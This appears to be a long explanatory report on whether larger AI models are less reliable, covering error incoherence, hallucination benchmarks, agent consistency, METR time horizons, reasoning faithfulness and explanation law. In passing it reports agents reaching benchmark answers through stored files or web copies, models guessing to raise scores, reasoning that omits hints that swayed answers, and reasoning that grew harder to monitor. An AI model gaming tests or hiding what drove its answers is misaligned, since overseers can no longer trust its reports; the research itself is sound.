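Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. They generally ran each task at least 30 times. In every setting, errors were more incoherent on tasks that required longer reasoning or more actions.

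Harder tasks tend to need longer reasoning, so difficulty could have caused the link between longer reasoning and incoherence. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts were substantially more incoherent. If customers give better models longer work, they should expect a larger share of the failures to be incoherent, whatever the size of the model.

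The effect of size was weaker and less consistent. The team compared Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on 5,700 general-knowledge questions, grouped by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made less total error in every group, and error fell fastest on the hardest questions. Incoherence also fell on easy questions, but on the hardest it stayed level or rose because bias shrank faster than variance. The researchers describe this trend as noisy. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models gave broadly similar results, except that Llama 3 did not become more incoherent with size on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

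In a cleaner but more artificial test, the researchers trained small networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks got closer to that point, and bias again fell faster than variance as size increased. Hägele and colleagues suggest that such models learn what to aim for sooner than they learn to pursue it consistently over many steps.

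None of these results shows that larger models make more scattered errors in absolute terms, which the first step of the ceiling argument requires. They do give a reason to expect that scattered errors will be the last to disappear on hard tasks. That supports a limit on which tasks firms let models do unchecked more than it supports a limit on model size.

### Catching scattered errors by repetition

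One advantage of scattered errors is that users can expose them by repeating the question. Suppose the airline runs Agent B twice on each refund request and sends the request to a clerk whenever the two decisions differ. Both decisions are right for 90.25% of requests and wrong for 0.25%, so the clerk gets the remaining 95 in every 1,000. The number of wrong decisions that go undetected falls from 50 to 2.5 per 1,000. The same procedure catches none of Agent A's errors, because its two decisions always agree.

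Hägele and colleagues tested a version of this by averaging up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question. Variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same, so incoherence fell. They note that averaging is often impractical for an agent that acts in the world. The airline can compare two decisions before it pays a refund, but it can't send two emails and then undo the one with the worse result.

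Repetition also fails if the model's errors look alike each time. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) argues that larger models increasingly make errors that such checks miss. The paper compared models word by word with a stronger model. Larger models started their responses closer to the stronger one, with an initial gap up to seven times smaller, but their knowledge then deteriorated more as the response went on. The share of squared error due to its spread rather than its average grew from 31% at 1.7 billion parameters to 49% at 14 billion. A common detection method, which looks for disagreement in meaning among several answers, raised the alarm about 30% less often in a state with nearly four times as many fabrications.

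If this result holds for the largest models, it would be the most direct support so far for step 1, since users would face errors that grow with model size and that a standard safeguard would miss. However, the study is a single-author preprint, and its models were small by current standards. It measured error against another model's predictions and spread across the words of a response, so the 49% is not comparable with the incoherence that Hägele and colleagues measured across repeated attempts.

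### Wrong answers and abstentions in current models

Zhou and colleagues suspected that the decline in abstention came from how developers train and score their models rather than from size itself. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a similar explanation, comparing language models to students who guess at hard exam questions. The false but plausible statements that result are called hallucinations.

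*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) traces hallucinations to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to predict text. Some facts follow no pattern, such as the birthday of a person whom only one obituary mentions. The researchers prove, for a simplified setting, that if a model's probabilities match its training data, the share of such facts it gets wrong will be at least about as large as the share that appear exactly once in that data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This limit does not depend on the number of parameters, so enlarging the model would not remove it.

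Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know". But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise the score but not lower it. If a wrong answer loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). That threshold is 0 without a penalty, 50% when L is 1 and 90% when L is 9.

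Two small OpenAI models illustrate the difference. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini was right 24% of the time, wrong 75% and declined to answer 1%, according to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini was right 22% of the time, wrong 26% and declined 52%. The older model ranks higher on accuracy, even though it gave about three wrong answers for every right one.

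Kalai and colleagues then gave the same questions to four leading models of late 2025. They also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, judges whether the answers agree, and declines to respond if they do not. The shares below follow from the scores they report with and without a penalty of 1.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
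| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

Three of the four models answered nearly every question, much as GPT-4 had in the 2024 study. Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of the questions, so scale does not make this behaviour unavoidable. The safeguard removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from the first three models and a third from Opus 4.5, but it also removed some right answers. Most of the errors in the first three models therefore varied enough to be caught by repeating the question once.

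Telling the models about the stakes helped less. When the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points for errors, the models declined more often, but without the safeguard all four still scored below zero, worse than if they had declined every question. Customers for whom an error would be serious therefore cannot yet make a model cautious enough just by telling it to be.

Scores on a test that penalises wrong answers have since improved quickly. *AA-Omniscience*, by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests factual knowledge in several professional fields. A model's score is the percentage of answers it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. When the test launched in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By early October 2026 the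 best score was 54, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

Newer models gave fewer wrong answers. Earlier in 2026, the most accurate model on Artificial Analysis's list was GPT-5.5, which was right on 57% of questions and scored 20, so it was wrong on about 37% and declined only 6%. Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model by October, was right on 68% and wrong on about 22%. The ratio of right to wrong answers thus doubled, from 1.5 to 3.1. Gemini 4 Carbon was not among the three most accurate entries, the lowest of which was right on 66%, so it was right on at most 66%. That means it was wrong on at most about 12%, and its ratio was at least 5.5.

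The 2024 pattern holds only in part. Most leading models still answer more questions than they should. Of the questions it did not get right, Fable 5.1 answered about 69% wrongly instead of declining. But gains in accuracy no longer come with more wrong answers, and newer models have a better ratio of right to wrong answers, which matters to users who don't check them. Because developers do not publish their models' sizes, outsiders cannot tell how much of this improvement comes from larger models and how much from better training.

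Some very small models still look safer by one measure. In the summer of 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's list. Of the questions it failed to get right, it answered only 1% wrongly and declined the rest. OpenAI explains that caution can be easier for a less capable model. A model with no Māori can decline any question in Māori, while one with a little has to estimate whether its answer is right. If MiniCPM5-1B got 5% of the questions right, it would give about five right answers for each wrong one, a better ratio than Fable 5.1's. A customer who could not tolerate errors might then prefer it, but would get no answer to about 94 questions in 100. With the safeguard of answering twice, Gemini 3 Pro gave nearly seven right answers for each wrong one on SimpleQA and still answered 70% of the questions.

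## Whether agents behave the same way twice

Before the airline lets an agent act alone, it has to know how consistently the agent will behave from run to run, because comparing two answers is little help once the agent has paid a refund. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured this consistency by running 15 models repeatedly on the same tasks.

### The Princeton tests

The Princeton team tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest, such as GPT-4 Turbo, date from early 2024, and the newest, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, from spring 2026. Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file reading or calculation and end in a short factual answer. In the airline part of τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or pays refunds under a set of rules. Other researchers had found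 mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26.

The team ran every task five times. Where the developer allowed it, they set the model's temperature to zero, which should remove the randomness in how it picks each word. The runs still differed. Tiny rounding errors vary with how busy the servers are and can change a word the model picks, and one changed word can lead an agent to take different steps.

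The researchers borrowed four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores below come from their website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Dimension | How the team tested it | Lowest and highest of 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeat each task and compare outcomes, actions and costs | 0.69 to 0.84 |
| Robustness | Reword the instructions, change data formats, and make a fifth of tool calls fail | 0.84 to 0.99 |
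| Predictability | Ask the agent afterwards how confident it is, and compare that with the result | 0.43 to 0.84 |
| Safety | Have another model look for broken rules and rate the harm | 0.77 to 1.00 |

Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The team reports safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster. "Predictability" is narrower here than elsewhere and covers only what an agent can report about its own failures. The predictability score is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result, so an agent that reports 90% confidence and fails scores 0.19 on that task.

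For outcomes, the team uses the same (2p − 1)² score as in the comparison of Agents A and B. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs, (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. A task also scores 1 if the agent fails all five runs, because it behaved the same way each time. An agent with zero error-incoherence therefore gets a perfect score no matter how many tasks it fails.

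An early draft of the study scored every task with mixed outcomes as 0, until four readers pointed out the mistake. The corrected score is slightly too high with only five runs. An agent that succeeds half the time by chance should score 0, but it will sometimes succeed or fail five times in a row, so it averages 0.2.

### What improved in two years

Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability rose only a little over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable.

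Reliability gains lag behind accuracy gains, but by less than it appears from the raw scores. Overall reliability on the Princeton tracker ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87, because even weak agents cope well with failed tool calls and changed data formats. The least reliable agent was right 16.7% of the time, and the most reliable 74.6%. The most reliable agent's shortfall from a perfect score is 58% smaller than the least reliable agent's in reliability and 70% smaller in accuracy.

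Some parts of reliability improved much more than others. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, ranges from 0.36 to 0.93 and has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination is the chance that an agent reports more confidence on a task it got right than on one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. The 15 agents score between 0.54 and 0.75, and the most accurate agent is one of the two that score 0.54. The airline could use that agent's stated confidence to estimate fairly well how many refunds went wrong, but it would get little help in finding which ones.

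Agents also remain sensitive to wording. When the team rewrote each instruction as a hurried customer might type it, with abbreviations and typos, the worst-affected agent succeeded about a quarter less often. On τ-bench, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, but wrong refunds and charges were still the most common violation.

Consistency was the main exception to the gains from size, with smaller models often matching or beating larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models' runs vary more because these models can solve a task in more ways. The consistency result is the study's most direct evidence for the ceiling argument's claim that larger models are less predictable.

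Part of the smaller models' advantage comes from the score itself, however, because a weak agent can be consistent by failing every time. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists an accuracy of 20.5% on τ-bench and an outcome consistency of 0.76 for this small Anthropic model from 2024. Rabanser and colleagues offer the same explanation for why some models were more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions. Consistent failure helps a customer rule out an agent, but it is not a reason to choose that agent over a larger one.

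The tracker's combined results for both benchmarks show what happens as accuracy rises:

| Agents | Accuracy | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest agent | 17% | 0.80 |
| Ten agents in the middle | 28% to 71% | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| Four most accurate agents | 75% to 80% | 0.81 to 0.87 |

Consistency is lowest among agents of middling accuracy, which can solve many tasks but not every time. The four most accurate agents are also the four most consistent. If their errors were spread evenly over all tasks, they would have scored about 0.4 to 0.5 for consistency, so most of their failures recur on the same tasks, as Agent A's do. Even with a consistency score of 0.87, between 14% and 20% of tasks had mixed outcomes. An airline that tried such an agent once on each type of request would misjudge how reliably it handles some of them.

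### How far the results reach

The study can't isolate the effect of parameter count. The models' sizes weren't published, so the team sorted the models by type, such as those sold as fast and cheap or those that reason at length. These types differ in training as well as size.

The team tested agents on only two benchmarks, one of them with 26 tasks, and used a single scaffold for each benchmark. A scaffold is the software that connects a model to its tools. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, judged safety and may have made mistakes. Setting the temperature to zero may have made the agents look steadier than they are in normal use.

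Flawed tests can make agents look worse than they are. When the team dropped the 24 flawed τ-bench tasks, predictability and safety improved for almost every agent, because an agent that solves a task correctly looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve. The team also found that agents could reach the GAIA answers through a stored file or copies of the benchmark on the web, and it blocked both routes before publishing the final results.

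Consistency is also not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be useless, so the team advises users to drop any measure that conflicts with what they want.

The team accepts that capability guarantees reliability only in a perfect model. An imperfect agent can score highly on a benchmark and still do badly when somebody rewords the request. The tracker's results on outcome consistency support believers in scaling, since the most accurate agents lead there, but its results on discrimination do not. How close to perfect an agent must be also depends on the length of the task.

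### How errors compound

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake completes a 69-step task about half the time, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.50. It completes a 22-step task about 80% of the time and a single step 99% of the time. If its success rate per step rises to 99.9%, it can complete tasks about ten times as long at the same overall success rates, or about 693, 223 and 10 steps.

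Agents succeed more often when they notice and fix their mistakes. An agent that errs on 5% of steps but fixes four in five of those errors has an effective success rate of 99% per step. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes agents' progress on long tasks mainly to their being more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

Users can also limit how much errors compound by checking the work in stages. Suppose a firm splits the 69-step task into three stages of 23 steps, checks each stage, and reruns any failed stage once. Each stage succeeds 79% of the time on the first attempt and 96% of the time with the rerun, so the whole task succeeds 88% of the time instead of 50%. This assumes that the checks catch every failure and that a rerun is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. If failures recur on the same tasks, as they mostly did for the best agents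 in the Princeton study, rerunning helps much less.

### The 50% and 80% time horizons

METR, a research organisation, measures how AI agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. Its researchers time skilled people on software tasks, run each model several times on the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people needed. The model's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve passes those success rates. Both are measured in human working time, and agents usually finish several times faster.

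An agent can have a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length and still get the same result every time on most of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks close to that length and always failed another third. Its outcomes varied only on the rest, so its outcome consistency on these tasks is at least 0.67.

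Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of METR's results. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. If its 50% horizon is h, its success rate on a task of length t is then

success = 2^(−t/h)

In Ord's model, each agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. The task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should always be 32% of that half-life. The model fits METR's data well, which Ord took as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole task.

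METR's figures for three Anthropic models show how far the real ratio can differ. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, so Claude Opus 4.5 appears twice.

| Model and task suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, original suite | about 50 min | about 15 min | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original suite | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 9% |
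| Claude Opus 4.5, larger suite | 5 h 20 min | 42 min | 13% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, larger suite | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at most 19% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is close to Ord's 32%, but Opus 4.5 is far below it. With a constant failure rate and a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, Opus 4.5 would complete 94% of 27-minute tasks. On METR's curve it completes 80%, so it fails about three times as often on these tasks as it would with a constant failure rate. A customer who saw only the 50% horizon would expect the agent to be much more reliable on everyday jobs than it is.

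### Why short tasks fail so often

Ord has since withdrawn the constant failure rate. Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which lets the risk of failure change during a task:

success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's original model. When k is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every AI model METR had tested, mostly near 0.6. Ord accepted this result in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

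With a k of 0.6, the 80% horizon should be about 15% of the 50% horizon. The 13% for Opus 4.5 on the larger suite is close to that, but the 9% on the original suite is lower. This puzzled Ord because Hamilton's estimate of k for Opus 4.5 was similar to that for other models. Ord suspected noise, since there is little data on any single model.

The average risk of failure can fall over time without agents getting more careful as they work. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, as GPT-5's results show. If agents fail the hard tasks early, the agents still working are mostly on easier tasks, so the average risk falls even if the risk within each task is constant.

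People also have a wide gap between their 50% and 80% horizons. Hamilton's k for people on these tasks is about 0.37, which would put their 80% horizon at 5% of their 50% horizon. People therefore do worse than an agent with the same 50% horizon on very short tasks and better on very long ones. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that METR's horizons probably understate progress towards human level because they demand the same success rate at every length. The objection is fair when comparing agents with people, but some customers need 80% success regardless of how well people do.

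The 80% figures are uncertain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. It distinguishes an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty from an 80% chance on a task picked at random. The chance of success is lower on a random task because very hard tasks pull the average down. For what is probably Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon is about 110 minutes by the average-task definition and 5 minutes by the random-task one. METR's figure was 42 minutes.

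People who work on METR's model replied in the comments that the 80% horizon had begun as an afterthought. One of them, a statistician, had built a similar model of random tasks and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. He suspected the reanalysis's estimates were low because it mixed tasks that people had completed with tasks whose length somebody had only estimated. Statisticians working from the same runs therefore disagree by more than a factor of ten about how long a task can be before an agent's success rate drops below 80%.

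### Catching up or rising in parallel

METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 and warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. The best models now solve so many of the tasks that few remain to show where they start to fail. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that choices in the analysis matter more as models solve more of the tasks, and that correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. According to the METR statistician, people had completed only about five of the 30 longest tasks, so the human times for the rest were estimates. By mid-August 2026, METR had added no newer model to the chart.

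The 80% horizon of Mythos Preview is 3 hours 6 minutes, which is still within the range that METR trusts. It is more than four times that of Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. It is impossible to tell from these two models whether the 80% horizon is catching up with the 50% horizon. If the true 50% horizon of Mythos Preview is 16 hours, its 80% horizon is 19% as long, up from 13% for Opus 4.5, but if it is 24 hours, the ratio has not changed.

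Older evidence suggests that the 50% and 80% horizons rise in parallel. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found similar trends for both, with 80% horizons roughly five times shorter. METR still describes the trends as very similar and expects the same at higher success rates. Hamilton's k has stayed near 0.6 as models improved, and almost all the progress has come from a lower risk of failure throughout the task. When k is constant, the horizons at all success rates grow in the same proportion.

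Agents still become more reliable on any given task when the horizons rise in parallel, but more slowly than the growth of the horizons suggests. The table shows how often an agent would fail a task that takes a person half an hour, under each of the two formulas.

| 50% horizon | Failures with a constant risk (k = 1) | Failures with a falling risk (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 29% | 37% |
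| 4 hours | 8% | 18% |
| 16 hours | 2% | 8% |

If the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, an agent's horizon must grow 46-fold, rather than tenfold, to cut its failures on short tasks to a tenth. Failures fall as the horizon grows under both formulas, so neither gives a customer a reason to prefer the older agent. METR compares successive models rather than models of different sizes, so its results do not show how much of this improvement comes from size.

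When the 50% and 80% horizons rise in parallel, agents can do a task some time before they can do it reliably. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and nine months later Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon longer than that. Customers who can check the work can therefore use agents for tasks of a given length well before customers who can't.

Customers who need 99% success would wait longer, and that wait is much harder to estimate. In the reanalysis of METR's data, horizons double about every 4.3 months. If that pace continued, agents would take a little over two years to go from 50% to 99% success on tasks of a given length under a constant risk of failure, and almost four years with a Weibull k of 0.6. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. Ord notes that 99% horizons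 are only a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the type of curve METR uses, and that the data are not enough to determine which is right.

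## Whether larger models are harder to explain, and where that bars their use

A high success rate is little help to a firm that has to give reasons for individual decisions. The airline might know that its agent gets 99% of refunds right and still be unable to tell a customer why the agent refused a particular claim. The airline may not know how the model computed the answer, whether the model's written reasoning led to that answer, or what the developer put into the model. Each kind of opacity needs its own evidence, because a developer can reduce one without reducing the others.

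### The internal computation

Anyone with a copy of a model can reproduce every calculation behind an answer, but a list of billions of calculations doesn't explain the answer. In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, Sarkar (2022) argues that larger models are harder to explain. Too much information overwhelms people, so an explanation has a maximum useful length, and an explanation of that length must leave out more as the model grows. A 100-word explanation has one word per 10 million parameters for a 1-billion-parameter model, but one word per 10 billion parameters for a 1-trillion-parameter model.

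The training data are no easier to survey. GPT-3 learned from about 245 billion words, and Sarkar calculates that a thousand people reading eight hours a day would need nearly four years to read them all.

But the details an explanation leaves out may not matter to the user. All the airline needs to know about Agent A's errors is that the agent refuses foreign-currency claims, no matter how many parameters it has. Sarkar himself points out that physicists model the flow of a fluid without tracking its particles, and that an employee can explain being late without psychoanalysis. His argument gives a reason to expect explanations of larger models to lose more detail, but it does not measure how much less useful they become.

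Interpretability researchers look for short, accurate descriptions of what happens inside a model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built a tool for this called the Jacobian lens. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers before it picks the next word. The lens estimates how a small change to the numbers at one layer would change those at the final layer, both at that point in the text and later on:

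J = average of (change at the final layer ÷ change at this layer)

J is a grid of numbers averaged across a thousand texts, with a separate grid for each layer. Multiplying a layer's numbers by its grid, then applying the model's last step for choosing words, produces a ranked list of words the model is disposed to use.

When Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, "halfway" and "done" ranked high at the middle layers, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. Other readings picked up a bug in code and a planted instruction in search results. The researchers also found that swapping one concept for another inside the model could change its answer, which is better evidence than a correlation between the words and the output.

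Suppose "fraud" ranked high while the airline's agent was writing that a claim had arrived too late. That would give a clerk good reason to check the file, but not enough evidence to cite fraud in the refusal letter. The lens lists concepts without showing how the model combines them. It works poorly for concepts that have no single-word name, is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers, and sometimes gives words that nobody can interpret. Well-practised computations can also bypass the part of the model the lens reads. Gurnee and colleagues consider it useful for monitoring but do not claim it is sufficient.

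A customer who rents a closed model cannot use the lens, because it needs access to the model's internal numbers. It is unknown whether the lens works better or worse on larger models. Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied large commercial models and leave open whether smaller ones have an equally rich readable part.

### Whether the written reasoning led to the answer

Many models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps would give the airline a ready-made explanation if the answer depended on them. Researchers call reasoning faithful when the answer does depend on it. They test for this by altering a step to see whether the answer changes, or by adding a hint to the question to see whether the reasoning mentions it.

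Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, used a puzzle in which four letters sit in four boxes and change places up to 24 times. Every step has one correct answer, and guessing would give the right answer about 4% of the time. Xin gave the model the start of a solution with one arrangement replaced by a wrong one, then counted how often the rest followed from the wrong arrangement. The results below are for the Qwen3 models.

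| Parameters | Answer follows the altered step | Right without written steps, two swaps | Right without written steps, four or more swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| 1.7 billion | 85% | 23% | 5% |
| 4 billion | 91% | 46% | 5% |
| 8 billion | 94% | 45% | 5% |
| 14 billion | 100% | 58% | 4% |

The smallest models often failed to follow the altered step because they could not keep track of the letters. But even on problems where a model's own steps had been correct up to that point, the share in which it followed the altered step rose with model size, from 44% to almost 100%. Larger models therefore relied more on their written steps in this puzzle. Steps that faithfully show a model's reasoning can be checked, but they can still be wrong. The larger models carried the planted error through to a wrong answer, and no model returned to the correct solution more than 6%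 of the time.

The results for two swaps suggest why other studies have found the opposite. A larger model can solve more short problems without writing out any steps, so the steps it does write for those problems may contribute little. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained small programs called probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal numbers. On general-knowledge questions, the probes could predict the answers of larger DeepSeek-R1 models earlier in the reasoning than those of smaller ones. The gap between what a probe could detect and what a reader could tell from the text was also narrower for smaller models.

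*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) records the same disagreement in earlier work. One study found that faithfulness peaked at about 13 billion parameters, and another that larger models were generally more faithful. The first study's scores ranged from under 10% to over 60% depending on the task, so its peak may not mean that far larger models are less faithful in general.

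Planted hints can test whether a model's written reasoning discloses what changed its answer, which is closer to what a refused customer wants to know. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions and added hints, such as an answer suggested by the user. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in the reasoning in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. The models ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, but their family and training predicted this rate better than their size. Three methods of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the exact percentages depend on the method used.

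*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) also found that training mattered more than size. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 relied more on its reasoning steps than the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3.2 did. Training by trial and error on reasoning problems was the best predictor of faithfulness, but models trained this way were also more easily swayed by a user's opinion.

Customers can learn more about what influenced a model's answer if they also see its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint swayed one of 12 open models. In 55.4% of them the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer did not, and in 11.8% neither did. A customer who reads only the answer would therefore learn of the hint in about a third of cases, compared with almost nine in ten for one who also reads the reasoning. A developer could close much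 of that gap by showing the reasoning, without changing the model's size.

Newer models can still be harder to follow than their predecessors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but does not attribute the change to size. The experts quoted by Fortune (2026) worried about Astra's looped design, in which text passes through the same layers repeatedly. They feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all. Looping adds computation without adding parameters, so it could make a model more opaque without making it larger.

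### What developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 items, such as whether they disclose their data sources, training compute and tests for risk. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), reports an average of 41 out of 100 for 13 companies, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest score so far, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each.

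Companies' habits changed less than the fall suggests. The researchers replaced or tightened many of the items in 2025, and they added four companies that averaged only 21.5. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Part of the decline is real, though, because some companies stopped publishing facts they had published before. OpenAI's score dropped by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and that of the French company Mistral by 37.

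Readers cannot tell from Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) whether companies disclose less about larger models, because some companies withhold their models' sizes. According to the index's website, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, earned no points for basic information about their models, which includes size. DeepSeek publishes its models' sizes but scored only 32.

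Releasing a model for download does not make it fully transparent. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. A bank could run such a model on its own computers and inspect every parameter, and still not know what data it was trained on.

The companies that sell mainly to businesses, including IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, disclosed far more than the rest. Perhaps business customers ask for this information, which would support part of the ceiling argument. But the best-known developers, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to aim for a high one. If they were losing many customers because of opacity, they could publish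 more without making their models smaller.

### Credit refusals in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant the specific main reasons, or notice of the right to request them. "You did not reach our minimum score" is not specific enough. The official commentary on the rule also requires the reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered.

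Traditional credit scoring makes this easy because the score is only a sum of points for separate factors. Suppose the airline also lends customers money for tickets and requires 600 points. Compared with a typical successful applicant, who scores exactly 600, one applicant loses 45 points for missed payments and 20 for a short credit history, and gains 25 for a high income. The total is 560, and the airline's letter can give the missed payments and the short history as the reasons.

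A language model could write an equally plausible letter that leaves out the factor that decided the case, just as many models in the hint experiments left out the hint. Such a letter would break the rule even if the refusal was sensible. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the Act for many lenders, wrote in a 2022 circular that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that leaves the lender unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The circular was guidance, but the duty comes from the Act and Regulation B. That duty can therefore bar lenders from letting a model of any size decide on credit when nobody can establish its reasons.

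The lender could look for the reasons by changing one fact in the application at a time and running the model again. That fails when two facts are each enough for a refusal. If the model refuses anyone with missed payments and anyone with a short credit history, an applicant with both is still refused when either fact is corrected alone, and the lender learns neither reason. The lender has to try combinations of changes, and there are 1,023 of these for an application with ten facts. A model that varies from run to run would need several runs of each.

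The number of combinations to test depends on how many facts the model receives, not on how many parameters it has. If the input is a form with ten boxes, a trillion-parameter model needs no more of these tests than a small one, though each run costs more. A model of any size is much harder to test this way if it reads a whole bank statement or a personal letter.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

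European law addressed automated decisions before it addressed large language models. Recital 71 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, mentions a right to an explanation of decisions made solely by automated means. Sarkar calls it a bold statement of principle, but weak and underspecified, and notes that legal scholars have criticized it for leaving people to challenge bad decisions themselves.

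The EU's Court of Justice clarified the duty in February 2025, in the case of a customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. It ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible account of how the system used their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Publishing a model's parameters would therefore not satisfy the court. The court said that showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough, so the kind of experiment described above might meet the duty for large and small models alike.

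The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when they are seriously affected by a decision that rests on certain high-risk systems, such as those used to assess creditworthiness or select job applicants. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, but it does not have to explain what each parameter contributed.

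Most of the Act's other duties for high-risk systems concern documentation, automatic logs, accuracy tests and human oversight. They permit these uses and set no maximum model size. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. An airline's refund decisions are not on the high-risk list.

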